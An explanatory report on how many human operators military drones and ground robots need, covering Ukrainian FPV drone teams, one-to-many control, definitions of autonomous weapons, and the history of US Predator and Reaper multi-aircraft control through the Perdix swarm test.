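# Fewer human operators per military robot, and robots that operate other robots

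## What does operating a military robot involve, and how are its operators counted?

A military robot is an unmanned vehicle that works in the air (where it is called a drone), on the ground or at sea, either steered remotely or working partly on its own. Small four-rotor drones cause most battlefield casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* (2026), a reprint from The Economist. Ground robots mostly run on wheels or tracks, which are simple and cheap but can't get past obstacles that a soldier can climb or wade through. For that reason, RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) forecasts that ground robots will matter most in supporting roles for the foreseeable future.

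Military robots carry no crew, but each still needs people to operate and support it. An operator steers, tasks or supervises a robot during a mission. Support personnel are the other people the robot needs, such as technicians, drivers, munitions handlers and analysts. The operator ratio is the number of operators divided by the number of robots working at the same time. Most problems with published ratios come from deciding whom to count as an operator.

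### One mission from planning to recovery

One example of operating a military robot is an attack with a first-person view (FPV) drone, a small drone that a pilot steers using the view from its camera and that is often used only once, as a weapon.

A command post passes target data to the team, and the team's navigator studies the terrain, routes and conditions, according to *FPV crew navigator*, a recruitment notice from the Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's military branch for robots. Long flights into defended airspace take much more preparation. According to Bronk and Watling's *Mass Precision Strike* (2024), a study for the London defence institute RUSI, planners of such flights need current maps of terrain and obstacles, the positions of air defences, and information on which radio frequencies either side is jamming, where and when. They use this data to set the route, altitude, navigation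 method and fallback options. Software has made the planning much quicker, but somebody still has to collect the input data.

At the launch site, an explosives engineer mounts and connects the charge. RSI Europe, a drone maker that also trains drone teams, considers this often the most dangerous job in a team that works from a fixed position, because the engineer has to leave cover. The pilot checks the camera, antennas and motors before every flight, according to *FPV Pilot*, Join UArmy's job description for recruits. Someone also puts up an antenna. If the team uses an airborne relay instead, a relay pilot flies a second drone to pass on the signal, landing it for fresh batteries and relaunching it throughout the mission.

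The pilot then flies the drone by hand, wearing video goggles. The navigator, who usually leads the team, watches the same video on a screen and often also has the view from a reconnaissance drone, operated by a separate team of two or three people. The navigator uses this wider view to guide the pilot towards the target with spoken directions such as "behind the building". RSI Europe's analyst Liudvikas Jaškūnas notes that the pilot may never see the target directly.

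Who decides to strike is less clear. Armies commonly divide an attack into six phases (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) and make particular people responsible for each. *Doctrine vs Reality*, an article on the Australian Army's professional-education site, The Cove, argues that an FPV drone "collapses that architecture into a single person", who sees a flat image at speed, decides and strikes with no other authority in between. RSI Europe's account conflicts with this, since its navigator receives targets from the command post and directs the pilot. RSI Europe sells team training and so has a reason to emphasise the team, but serving Ukrainian pilots also describe teams. The article is still partly right, because a navigator adds a second observer and a link to headquarters, which is not the same as an independent check on the decision.

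FPV drones do not come back, and many never reach a target. Drawing on interviews with the Ukrainian General Staff in November 2023, Bronk and Watling estimated that about one in five did. Another drone has to observe the result, and the navigator logs it. The reconnaissance and relay drones do return, and people recover, recharge and relaunch them.

Between missions, repair specialists strip damaged drones for parts, and programmers change the control signals because the enemy learns to jam them. In mid-2023, a new control or navigation system stayed at peak effectiveness for about two weeks. Bronk and Watling found that after six to twelve weeks, the enemy knew enough to start jamming it effectively across the front.

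### Who steers, and who decides on force

The FPV pilot's work is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot continuously from a distance. Under supervisory control, the machine steers itself, while a person sets goals and limits and steps in when needed. RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms* (2026), by guest author Richard Drake, gives sample orders such as "orbit and search this area" or "investigate this track". The software handles routine navigation and keeps the drones out of each other's way, while the operator authorises engagements (single uses of force against a target) and assigns new tasks as the situation changes. Directing several robots at once in this way is called one-to-many control.

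A swarm is a group of robots that share information and adjust to one another without a human command for each move. The drones in a light show are not a swarm in this sense, because a computer on the ground tracks every drone and sends each its commands. Bronk and Watling think this arrangement is impractical in war, because the enemy would disable the whole group by striking the ground station. The coordination in a swarm can be crude. Russian V2U attack drones have wings of different colours that mark their place in a queue, and if the second drone sees the first one miss, it attacks the same target. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may jump the queue, and the drones behind it may follow.

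Writers use the word "swarm" loosely. Bronk and Watling reserve it for four or more networked drones. The Economist uses "mini-swarm" for a group of three drones from the Ukrainian firm Swarmer, one scout and two bombers under a single operator. Robert Tollast, in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), prefers "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" for nearly everything that exists today and reserves "swarm" for groups that react to new situations by themselves.

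How much a person steers a robot is separate from how much that person decides about its use of force. A human may have to approve each attack beforehand (often called "in the loop"), may watch and be able to veto an attack that the machine has chosen ("on the loop"), or may have no involvement after switching the weapon on ("out of the loop"). For example, drones under Pasika, a control system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, fly themselves to an area and circle there until they receive an instruction to strike targets that the operator has identified, so the operator still approves the strike but no longer steers.

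The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by ..." (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The category includes weapons that an operator supervises, so a weapon with a human veto still counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the current directive dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the directive still defines an operator as a person, so controlling software does not count as one.

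The American rules do not require approval of every attack either. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the human-in-the-loop requirement officials often cite does not exist. The U.S. Department of Defense requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) complains that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. An operator ratio does not distinguish between these categories, because a person who approves every strike and a person who can only call one off both count as one operator.

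### Three counts of one small-drone team

Published figures for the number of people per FPV drone in Ukraine range from one to six, and they can all be right because they count different roles. Drake counts one operator per drone. In Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots*, a pilot who commands a section in Ukraine's 22nd Mechanized Brigade describes a basic team of three, with a pilot, a spotter and a technician. The Economist reports that even the smallest drone can need up to six people "to control and maintain" it, unless it flies a pre-programmed path. The table groups the people in RSI Europe's description by how broad a count has to be to include them.

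| Who is counted | People for one FPV drone in flight |
|---|---|
| The pilot alone | 1 |
| Everyone at the launch site: pilot, navigator, explosives engineer, with a relay pilot if there is a relay drone and a driver if the team is mobile | 3 to 5 |
| Everyone who supports the team: the people above, a reconnaissance team of two or three, a fire support officer at the command post, and a share of repair, supply and other staff | 6 to 9, plus the shared staff |

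The last row is a simple sum, so it is too high where one reconnaissance team or one officer serves several FPV teams. The Economist does not specify which six people it counts, but its figure includes maintenance, so it probably falls between the second and third rows.

The shared staff are easy to overlook. Tollast observes that the British Army has several hundred trained tactical drone operators, probably less than half a percent of the force, and that Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces are usually described as less than 5% of Ukraine's. He calls such figures misleading because drivers and specialists in communications, bomb assembly, electronic warfare and engineering support each operator. Counting by job category can also leave people out. In the vacancies listed alongside the Unmanned Systems Forces' *FPV crew assistant operator*, a drone technician is classed as a combat post and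 an FPV laboratory engineer as a non-combat one, so a count of combat posts would include only the technician. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025), who interviewed people on site in Ukraine, use "the crew" more broadly, for the military, volunteers, NGOs and drone schools together.

In larger units, too, the ratio depends on who is counted. Bronk and Watling describe a hypothetical platoon that can launch 24 strike drones at once from four vehicles, each carrying a driver, a communicator and an operator. That is one operator for every six drones, or one person for every two if the drivers and communicators are included. The platoon also relies on a logistics company with its own repair platoon, and on an intelligence and headquarters company whose staff plot flight paths and rewrite software. Bronk and Watling do not say how many people are in these companies, so the ratio that includes support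 staff is unknown.

Armies with identical crews can correctly report different numbers of people per robot, depending on how they count the robots. The same study assumes that keeping one reconnaissance drone constantly in the air far behind the front takes three aircraft (one flying, one in preparation or on its way, one coming back) and six people in two vehicles. That makes two people per drone owned and six per drone in flight. A company with six such vehicle pairs, 36 people in all, could cover six areas in a short surge but only three over a longer period, or twelve people for each drone kept in the air.

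A claim of "one operator, many drones" usually refers to the pilot's row of the table, as with Swarmer's single operator and three drones. Somebody presumably armed the two bombers, charged the batteries and drove the team to its position, but the report of that mission doesn't mention them. If a team of pilot, navigator and explosives engineer receives software that lets the pilot direct three drones instead of one, the first count improves threefold. The second improves as much only if one engineer can arm three drones in the time available. If the job takes three engineers, the launch site has five people for three drones, or about 1.7 people per drone, down from three. The reconnaissance team may have as much work as before, and the repair workshop could well have more, because it has three times as many drones to keep flying.

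The first count is still the right one for asking how many robots a person can handle before performance drops (the fan-out), and it is also useful because pilots take time to train. But it is a poor guide to how many soldiers an army will save. Jaškūnas says that until swarm technology matures, flying six FPV drones at once takes six complete teams, with extra coordination above them. That is a vendor's judgement about current practice, and systems such as Pasika have already begun to test it on a small scale.

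### Hours in the danger zone

All three counts treat a person in a trench and a person in a workshop as equal, although protecting the person in the trench is a large part of the reason for buying robots. InformNapalm, a Ukrainian open-source intelligence community, proposed a different measure in September 2026, when Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, launched an "Army of Robots". He wants robots to replace people on the battlefield, and according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative* (2026), he is aiming for a successful assault with no infantry within twelve months.

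In *Армия роботов*, written for the Ukrainian outlet Focus, Воробьева (2026) reported InformNapalm's reply that people have to charge, repair, program and arm the machines, and evacuate them when they are damaged. InformNapalm therefore suggested asking how many human-hours in the kill zone an army has replaced with machine-hours, and how many people in the rear it needs to sustain those machines.

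InformNapalm offered no formula or data, but an invented example can illustrate the measure. Suppose a ground robot takes over a supply run on which four soldiers would each have spent three hours under fire. This removes 12 human-hours from the danger zone. Five people in the rear each spend four hours steering, loading, charging and repairing the robot, for a total of 20 human-hours. The army has used more labour, and its operator ratio looks poor, but many commanders would accept that to keep soldiers out of danger.

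This measure also has problems. It depends on where the danger zone is drawn, and drone crews are often inside it. Bronk and Watling report daily artillery strikes on drone control antennas in Ukraine, and an explosives engineer who leaves cover to support a robot is also spending human-hours in danger. A machine-hour does not necessarily replace a human-hour, since a commander may send a robot where he would never have sent a soldier. Some human-hours also remain, because even after the best-known assaults by ground robots alone, Ukrainian units did not consider the ground taken until soldiers stood on it, according to The Kyiv Independent.

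## Why do armed forces want fewer operators per robot?

Armed forces and drone makers say they want each operator to direct more robots because trained operators are scarce, jamming cuts the radio links operators depend on, separately flown drones are hard to coordinate, and the enemy hunts the people who fly them. There is good evidence that these problems exist, but it is less certain that using fewer operators per robot is the right remedy, because most of the problems also have other solutions.

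### Recruits, training and factories

The US Army now has enough drones to equip units that lack qualified pilots. In September 2026, Col. Gregory Merkl, who runs the Army's part of a roughly $1 billion Pentagon drone-buying programme, said that the Army had fielded 10,000 drones and was fielding 30,000 more, enough to supply every squad. Military Times' *As experimental drone battalion ends, Army aims to push drones* (2026) reports that every platoon could already use them, but the Army still had to get qualified pilots to the squads. MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones* reports that Merkl also wants soldiers to practise against jamming at their home bases, so they would need to learn more than how to fly.

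The Army was also finding a limit to how many unmanned systems a unit could handle, Seck (2025) reported in *No drones for Army squads, teams, 25th Infantry Division leader says*. Specialist training is still small, with about 30 soldiers training in Arizona as tactical drone specialists in August 2026, according to Nieberg (2026) in *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school*.

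Drake estimates that training one operator of a traditional, remotely piloted weapon takes three to four weeks. At that rate, 10,000 operators would need roughly 600 to 800 person-years of instruction. But some Ukrainian schools train operators in under two weeks for less than $1,000, according to *The Future of Drones in Ukraine*, a conference report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Ukraine's Orion unit claims that five days of training are enough for the Vampire, a heavy six-rotor drone, according to Censor.NET's *Orion unit begins testing Vampire drone control from any point on planet*.

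A short course does not necessarily produce a good pilot, and *Engines of war*, citing RUSI, notes that the share of FPV drones that reach their targets depends partly on the pilot's skill. Still, the range of training times, from five days to four weeks, suggests that an army can save a lot of training time by choosing drones that are easier to fly, without changing the number of operators per drone.

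Training capacity matters as well as course length. Tollast calls Ukraine's capacity small, with 5,000 people trained in 2025, but does not say which schools or types of operator the figure covers. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation, puts Ukraine's production of FPV drones that year at close to three million. In The Jerusalem Post's *Factories can now build drones faster than armies can learn*, Rubi Liani argues that if every new aircraft needs another operator, training will always fall behind production. His article promotes the control software of the drone maker XTEND.

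Making drones faster than operators can be trained is a problem mainly when an army wants many drones in the air at the same time, or when the robots are reusable and sit idle without an operator. The two Ukrainian figures work out to about 600 FPV drones a year for each newly trained operator. An FPV drone is closer to ammunition than to an aircraft, so one pilot could use up all 600 one after another, at fewer than two a day. Ukraine also has the pilots it trained in earlier years.

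Russia is having trouble recruiting for its drone units, if Ukraine's figures are right. Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief of Ukraine's armed forces, said that Russia had recruited 14,500 people on contract for these units since the start of 2026, about 21% of its annual plan. At an even pace, it would have reached about 42% by the end of May. Censor.NET's *In field of FPV drones, Defence Forces outnumber Russian Federation* (2026) also quotes him as saying that an attempt to recruit students had disappointing results.

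Syrskyi has an obvious interest in describing Russia as struggling, but even by his account, it responded by seeking more operators. In Censor.NET's *More than 33,000 occupiers were neutralised by Armed Forces’ USF units*, he put Russia's drone troops at 80,000, with plans for 165,500 in 2026 and nearly 210,000 by 2030. Smaller professional armies are less able to add operators, and Drake warns that NATO countries cannot count on having the manpower or training capacity for one operator per drone.

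### Jamming, crowded channels and joint attacks

An FPV pilot who flies by radio needs one link to send commands and another to receive video. The pilot loses control if the enemy jams the first and can't see if the enemy jams the second. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak veteran who served six months in a Ukrainian FPV team, describes these weaknesses in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025). Even a big tree can block the signal, according to Jalopnik's *Why Cheap FPV Drones Aren't The Future Of Airpower*, which summarises his article.

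Jajcay also complains that few radio channels are available for video and control. Two nearby teams on the same channel disrupt each other, so adding pilots does not always put more drones in the air. A lower operator ratio does not solve this by itself, because one operator watching live video from ten drones needs as many video links as ten pilots do. The demand for radio links falls only if the drones can steer themselves and transmit less, and one person may then be able to direct several of them. Jamming and congestion are therefore reasons to automate the steering, and the lower operator ratio is a by-product.

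A drone can also trail an optical fibre that carries its commands and video, so the enemy can't jam the link and the drone takes up no radio channel. The opinion article *Fiber-optic drones show profound limits of ‘cutting-edge’ weapons* treats the use of such drones by both Russia and Ukraine as an admission that the link is the weak point of any remotely operated system. But each fibre-optic FPV drone still needs its own pilot, so the cable doesn't reduce the number of operators per drone.

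Coordination is a stronger reason for putting several drones under one person. Tollast argues that dozens of drones attacking at once could exhaust defences such as Arena, a Russian system that shoots down incoming weapons close to a vehicle. The drones would have to arrive at nearly the same time, but separate pilots launch from different places, fly different routes and lose their signals at different moments. Somebody has to tell the pilots whose drones arrive early to wait, and a small drone carrying explosives can't circle for long before its battery runs down.

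Drake argues that each extra drone adds another video feed and another chain of decisions, so a joint mission breaks up into individual flights. He wants one operator to direct a group in which one drone finds the target, another confirms it, another strikes it, and another jams the defences or acts as a decoy. There is little battlefield evidence for his argument. Tollast mentions signs that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones, launched without suitable planning software, were less efficient than smaller ones. Those were long-range attacks, where much of the difficulty is planning the routes beforehand, so they are weak evidence about FPV pilots who have to time an attack together.

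### Operators as targets

Ukraine's chief commander, Syrskyi, claimed that Ukrainian forces hit nearly 10,000 Russian drone-operator positions in May 2026 (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine’s drone output grew 12.7% month-on-month, but chief commander says don’t relax*), up from more than 7,700 in April (LB.ua). These figures are unverified, and they count positions, not people. They may include the same position several times, and a hit does not mean that the crew died.

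Russia does the same to Ukrainian operators. Its best-known drone organisation, Rubicon, typically attacks drone teams and supply targets well behind the front line, according to *Inside Rubicon* (2026), a study from the American foreign-policy institute FPRI. David Axe writes in Euromaidan Press that Ukraine relies on drones to stop Russian advances, so Russian forces try to suppress the operators first and then send small groups of infantry through the gap. People are also harder to replace than machines, as a Ukrainian operator points out in Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025).

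An enemy can find an operator by locating the antenna. Hindustan Times' *Drones don’t just blow up the enemy* reports that a receiver on a lorry with a ten-metre antenna can detect transmitters about 13 km away, while the same receiver on a drone at 1,000 metres can detect them at 130 km. Because the Earth is curved, the distance to the horizon grows with the square root of height, so a receiver a hundred times higher can detect transmitters ten times further away. The German manufacturer Aaronia claims that three of its drone-mounted receivers together can locate a transmitter to within 25 metres from up to 75 km away. In late October 2026, Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces reported hitting 86 Russian crew antennas and 36 launch points in a single day, according to Novyny.LIVE.

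With fewer operators near the front, the enemy has fewer people and antennas to find. Drake adds that a small team can work from a protected position and move often. It can also use relays to reach its drones, which keeps the most visible transmitter away from the team.

In an invented example, ten three-person teams each fly one drone from separate positions, and the enemy has a 2% chance of hitting any given position in a day. On average, 0.6 people a day are in a position that is hit. If a single three-person team flies all ten drones from one position, the figure falls to 0.06. The expected number of drones put out of action stays at 0.2 a day, but a single hit now stops all ten. The risk to that position may also rise above 2%, since it may transmit more and is a more valuable target. The army would therefore want a second team ready to take over.

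Armies can also protect pilots by moving them further away. Orion, the Ukrainian unit that flies the Vampire, has tested flying it over satellite internet with the pilot hundreds of kilometres from the front. One of its officers told Censor.NET that this gives pilots "effectively 100% protection against being struck". That overstates the protection, because Ukraine is under long-range attack, and somebody presumably still has to load and recharge the drone near the front. But the pilot is much safer, even though the army uses just as many pilots as before.

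### Richard Drake's argument about attention

Drake's 2026 commentary, *One Operator, Many Platforms*, combines these motives in one argument. Cheap, expendable robots make large numbers affordable again, but most still need at least one operator each, so the number of people available to watch them limits how many a force can use at once. If software does the routine flying and alerts the operator only when a decision is needed, a force can grow without adding people at the same rate. Drake also argues that robots need frequent updates to keep ahead of enemy countermeasures, and that each update requires new training, which is harder to manage with thousands of individual pilots.

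He has a direct commercial interest in this conclusion. RUSI's *Dr Richard Drake*, the biography linked from the commentary, lists him as head of Anduril UK since 2023. Drake told FlightGlobal that Anduril UK, the British arm of an American defence company, aims to perfect "one-to-many" autonomy using its Lattice control software, which can also run on other manufacturers' aircraft. Anduril was also one of seven companies shortlisted for Nyx, a British project with an expected budget of £100 million for drones that work alongside Apache helicopters. Bids were due in mid-March 2026, and RUSI had published the commentary by 6 March.

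Drake advises governments to reward suppliers for integrating new equipment and updating software quickly, which suits a company like Anduril. He also recommends open standards and warns against dependence on one vendor, which would help Anduril's competitors too. Drake's interest doesn't make him wrong, but he cites no source for his figures on training time and crew size and presents no trial in which one-to-many control did better.

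His argument is most convincing for an army that can't recruit many more operators. Easier drones shorten the training, but a pilot who learned in five days still has to watch one screen and fly one drone. Only automation lets that person do something else during the flight. An army with plenty of recruits can train more pilots instead, as Russia apparently intends to. It is also uncertain how much of a pilot's attention the software frees. Even Liani, who shares Drake's commercial perspective, acknowledges that as flying becomes easier, the hard part becomes monitoring and troubleshooting several drones at once.

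### Does automation remove the work or move it?

The main objection to the manpower argument is that automation may move people from flying to maintenance, software and analysis without reducing the total. Modern War Institute's *Building the Army's Human Advantage* supports part of this objection, arguing that as software takes over navigation and target recognition, soldiers move to supervising the machines, checking their recommendations and managing the networks that connect them. It says the US Army will need dedicated careers for this work, which many soldiers now do on top of their other duties.

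One of Drake's figures supports the objection. He says older drone systems can need 150 to 200 people per aircraft, counting maintenance, piloting and targeting crews. If most of those people are not pilots, letting one pilot fly several aircraft removes only a small part of the total. However, Maj. Gen. Clair Gill, who heads the US Army's aviation centre, says in Military Times' *Drones ‘change everything’ about combined arms combat, US Army aviation chief says* (2026) that many earlier drones were larger and took more people to operate. So the number of people per drone can fall, but Gill is comparing large aircraft with small ones, which does not show that one-to-many control caused the reduction.

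A simple calculation shows what the dispute turns on. The table uses an invented unit that keeps 30 drones working at once.

| Arrangement | Operators | Support personnel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator per drone, two support personnel per drone | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| One operator per ten drones, support unchanged | 3 | 60 | 63 |
| One operator per ten drones, three support personnel per drone | 3 | 90 | 93 |

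In the second row, the number of operators falls by 90%, but the whole unit shrinks by only 30%. In the third row, the extra support work cancels the saving. This happens when each drone needs 0.9 additional support personnel, which equals the number of operators per drone that the software removed. These figures exclude programmers and other central staff. A team of 20 programmers would cancel most of the saving in the second row if it served one such unit, but very little of it if it served 50.

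To find out whether one-to-many control reduces the number of people needed, an army would have to compare similar units doing the same job with and without it, over several months of real or realistic operations. It would need to include everyone involved, even contractors and programmers in the rear, and count how many people it takes to achieve a fixed result, such as watching an area around the clock or hitting a given number of targets. A short demonstration wouldn't be enough, because repairs, software updates and retraining build up over time. Total headcount would be misleading too, since an army that saves operators may use them to fly more drones and end up with as many people as before.

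The comparison should also record how many hours people spend in the danger zone, as InformNapalm proposed, and what skills the new jobs need. If those jobs require software engineers, who may be harder to recruit than pilots, the army would have replaced a shortage of pilots with a shortage of engineers.

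## How has the ratio changed in military programmes since the Predator?

In 2006, US Air Force pilots supporting the war in Iraq flew up to three Predator drones at once. In December 2023, a single crew flew three of the Predator's successors, and the trade press still described it as a major step forward. Outside Ukraine, plans and demonstrations have involved far fewer operators per robot for more than twenty years, but the ratio in routine service has changed much less.

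### Two hundred people for one patrol

The Predator (MQ-1) was an armed reconnaissance drone that could stay in the air for more than 24 hours. A U.S. Air Force fact sheet lists a remote crew of two, a pilot who flies the aircraft and a sensor operator who points its cameras. Its larger successor, the Reaper (MQ-9), also needs a pilot and a sensor operator. An intelligence coordinator works with them on most missions, so the core crew can be counted as two or three people.

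The Air Force plans its drone operations by the number of combat air patrols rather than the number of aircraft. A patrol, or orbit, keeps one drone over an area around the clock. This takes several crews working in shifts and about four aircraft, because the other aircraft are flying to or from the area or are in maintenance. A crew near the airfield handles take-off and landing, and in between, a crew that may be thousands of miles away controls the drone by satellite.

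*Consolidating the Revolution* (Deptula, 2017) gives a breakdown of the staff for one patrol. Deptula is a retired Air Force general who heads the Mitchell Institute, an American centre that studies air power.

| Part of the patrol | People | Main jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Mission control | 54 | 10 pilots, 10 sensor operators, 10 mission coordinators, plus maintenance and leadership |
| Launch and recovery | 61 | 4 pilots and 4 sensor operators; nearly everyone else maintains the aircraft |
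| Analysis of the video and signals | 95 | 30 people on video and 12 on intercepted signals, plus maintenance, leadership and other staff |

The total is 210, which Deptula rounds to 200. Pilots and sensor operators make up 28 of the 210, or 13%, and pilots alone make up 7%.

These figures can be used to test Richard Drake's claim, in his commentary for RUSI, that older drones can need 150 to 200 people each. Clausen writes in the U.S. Air Force article *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities* that every patrol requires "nearly 200 Airmen" from more than 30 career fields, including weather forecasting. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* puts the number per patrol at about 170.

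So Drake's numbers are about right for each drone kept over a target, but not for each drone in the inventory. Two hundred people for four aircraft is about 50 per aircraft. Air Combat Command's *RQ-1/MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (Retired)* gives about 55 people for a system of four Predators, or 14 per aircraft, but it covers only deployed operations. That figure and Drake's cover different people and different numbers of aircraft, so the more than tenfold difference between them doesn't mean that the Predator's staff grew by that much.

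The Air Force's high-altitude Global Hawk needed even more people, about 260 per patrol, of whom about 160 analysed images. It would have needed those analysts even if it had flown itself perfectly.

The number of people per patrol may have fallen without any change in the crew. The U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) records 2,100 drone personnel in 2005 and forecasts 9,900 in 2017. Deptula counts eight patrols in 2005, which gives about 260 people per patrol. If the Air Force had kept the 65 patrols it planned, the 2017 figure would be about 150. But the 2005 staff probably included many people hired and trained for patrols that had not yet started, and both totals may include people who worked on drones other than Predators and Reapers. The comparison is too rough to show a real gain in efficiency.

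### One pilot for four Predators

*ONE MAN, MANY ROBOTS* (2003) describes an early test in the California desert in which one pilot operated three 200-pound drones at once, although the manoeuvres were basic.

Two years later the Air Force tried the idea on the Predator, under the name multi-aircraft control. Testers flew two Predators with one pilot over Nevada on 12 and 13 September 2005, and four on the next two days. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*, the pilot could actively engage a target with one aircraft while the other three flew nearby on standby. Each Predator still had its own sensor operator, who kept collecting video even when the pilot was attending to another aircraft.

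Four Predators flown the usual way take eight people, four pilots and four sensor operators. Under multi-aircraft control, one pilot flies all four aircraft and the four sensor operators remain, for a total of five. This cuts the number of pilots by 75% but the total number of operators by only 37.5%, from 2 per aircraft to 1.25.

The system reached operational capability in March 2006, and the Air Force flew a first sortie with it over Iraq. *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* (Dumboski, 2006) reported that July that pilots of the 15th Reconnaissance Squadron had started with one and two aircraft, had moved up to three, and were to reach four by January 2007. The squadron's director of operations said the system let his unit fly more sorties per pilot and per ground control station, and stations were in short supply. His pilots were learning the system on real missions,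 so this counts as service use, but by one squadron still in training.

In 2009, one aircraft per crew was still, or once again, the normal arrangement. SatNews' *Multiple “Flying Remotely By The Seat Of Their Fatigue Pants” Is U.S.A.F* (2009) reports that General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force's chief of staff, said the service flew one Predator with one crew from one ground station, and called this "a very Neanderthal way of operating".

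### A deadline of 2012

Two months after Schwartz's remark, the Air Force published its drone plan, *AF UAS Flight Plan 2009-2047* (Mathewson, 2009), which set out how many pilots 50 Reaper patrols would need.

Under the existing system, each patrol needed 10 pilots to cover all shifts, or 500 for all patrols. Another 70 would only fly aircraft to and from their patrol areas, bringing the total to 570. With multi-aircraft control, planned for 2012, each ground station would handle two patrols and one aircraft in transit. Each patrol would then need five pilots, with no separate pilots for transit flights, so the total would fall to 250. In a third stage, which had no date, software would fly half of the patrols while 25 pilots monitored them, reducing the total to 150.

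The first saving is 56%, which matches the plan. The plan's figure for the third stage is 64%, but going from 570 to 150 saves 74%. These percentages cover only pilots. At Deptula's 210 people per patrol, 50 patrols need about 10,500 people, so removing 320 pilots would cut the whole staff by only about 3%. But the Air Force cared about pilots in particular because they were the scarce group.

Mathewson compared the change to automating a container port, where a conventional port needs four operators per crane and an automated one needs one operator for six cranes. Crane work suits automation because the yard is closed, the loads are standard and no one is trying to interfere. A quiet surveillance flight has some of the same regularity, but an attack or an emergency does not.

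The Air Force did not meet the 2012 date. Its 2014 *RPA Vector*, which replaced the 2009 plan, still treated multi-aircraft control as a future capability and called its use "mission and environment dependent". By 2017, Deptula was showing the same manpower chart with "TBD" in place of 2012. *Air Force Wants to Decrease Manning for Its UAVs* (2018) reported that the Air Force was still looking for ways to manage its drones with fewer people.

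### Why multi-aircraft control did not become normal

No official explanation for the lapse has come to light, so any reason is an inference. The strongest evidence concerns the pilot's workload.

McGrogan and Schneider (2011) built a computer model of a Predator pilot's work for *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control*, a thesis at the Air Force's graduate school. The model simulates mission tasks, such as flying, talking on the radio and preparing a strike, and scores the pilot's mental load at each moment. The score rises when tasks overlap, particularly if they compete for the same mental resource. Serving drone pilots helped check the model and set a threshold of 60, above which a pilot's performance may suffer over long periods.

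With one or two aircraft on quiet missions, the simulated pilot spent 91% of the time below a score of 25 and never reached the threshold. With three or more aircraft, conflicts between tasks built up quickly. With four, the pilot was over the threshold 21% of the time, even when nothing unusual happened. When the model included events such as strikes and emergencies, scores regularly passed 100, which the thesis calls "unmanageable". Much of the load came from communication and would have remained even if the flying had been automated.

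This was a simulation, and Air Force pilots had already flown three real Predators at once. The two findings are compatible if the real flights were mostly quiet. The system's designers assumed they would be, since they expected the pilot to fight with one aircraft while the others waited. Because two aircraft may need the pilot at the same time, the Air Force has to keep a spare pilot ready to take one over, and each spare pilot reduces the saving.

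Such moments probably became more likely as the air war changed. According to Deptula's figures, Reaper crews used weapons on about 6% of sorties in 2010 and 31% in the first half of 2017. If sorties are independent, the chance that at least two out of four include a strike rises from about 2% to 37%. A sortie lasts many hours, so two strikes on the same day may not happen at the same time. Even so, a system designed for one busy aircraft and three quiet ones suited the flying of 2017 less well than that of 2010.

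Transit flights are better suited to having one crew handle several aircraft, because they are long and usually uneventful. *RPA Vector* noted that mission crews could spend several hours flying a single aircraft to its area, and proposed a special workstation from which one crew could handle several at once. In the 2009 plan, transit accounted for 70 of the 570 pilots, so automating it would have reduced the number of pilots needed by about 12% without requiring anyone to control several aircraft in combat.

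Another way to reduce crew numbers was to combine the pilot and sensor operator positions. The World (2015) reported that Lieutenant General Robert Otto had proposed a redesigned cockpit in which one person could fly the aircraft and work the sensors on some missions. The Predator and Reaper force then needed about 1,000 pilots and 1,000 sensor operators. On missions that one person could handle, four aircraft would have needed four people, one fewer than with multi-aircraft control, but each person would still have flown only one drone.

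The Air Force also tried to get more out of each aircraft. Mathewson's 2009 plan included a sensor that would let a Reaper send 13 video views to different users, and a later version that would send 65. A pilot would still fly only one aircraft, but it would watch many places. Without better software, the extra video would add work for the people who analyse it, who were already the largest group in Deptula's table.

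Multi-aircraft control had returned by 6 December 2023, when a single crew from Air Force Special Operations Command controlled three Reapers, according to Roza (2024), in *AFSOC Flies 3 Reapers With One Crew In Shift Towards Near-Peer Conflict*. The number of aircraft was no higher than in California in 2003 or over Iraq in 2006. The aircraft were larger and the command's purpose was now to prepare for war against an enemy of similar strength, but the flight was again a step towards a capability rather than the normal way to fly Reapers.

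### Fifty drones, then a hundred

While the Air Force struggled to have one operator control more than three or four large aircraft, researchers were flying far more small ones at once because they had stopped steering each aircraft separately.

Early attempts depended heavily on people and computers on the ground. Robert Tollast, writing for RUSI, describes experiments at MIT in 2006 that took weeks to plan. A ground computer fed data to a small number of drones, which had too little computing power on board to work out their own moves.

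In August 2015, researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California flew 50 small fixed-wing drones from one ground control station. A single operator commanded the drones in groups, and autopilots flew them. People on the airfield still had to prepare the drones and put them on the launcher, so the ratio of 50 drones to one operator applies only to drones already in the air. Tollast says that limited onboard computing power was still holding this work back.

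That constraint eased when the chip maker Nvidia brought out a small graphics computer, the TX1, later in 2015. In October 2016 the Pentagon used the new hardware in a test of Perdix, a drone small enough for a fighter to drop from a flare dispenser. Navy jets released about 100 of them over California. People on the ground told the group what to do, and the drones decided among themselves how to arrange the formation and fill the gap if one dropped out.

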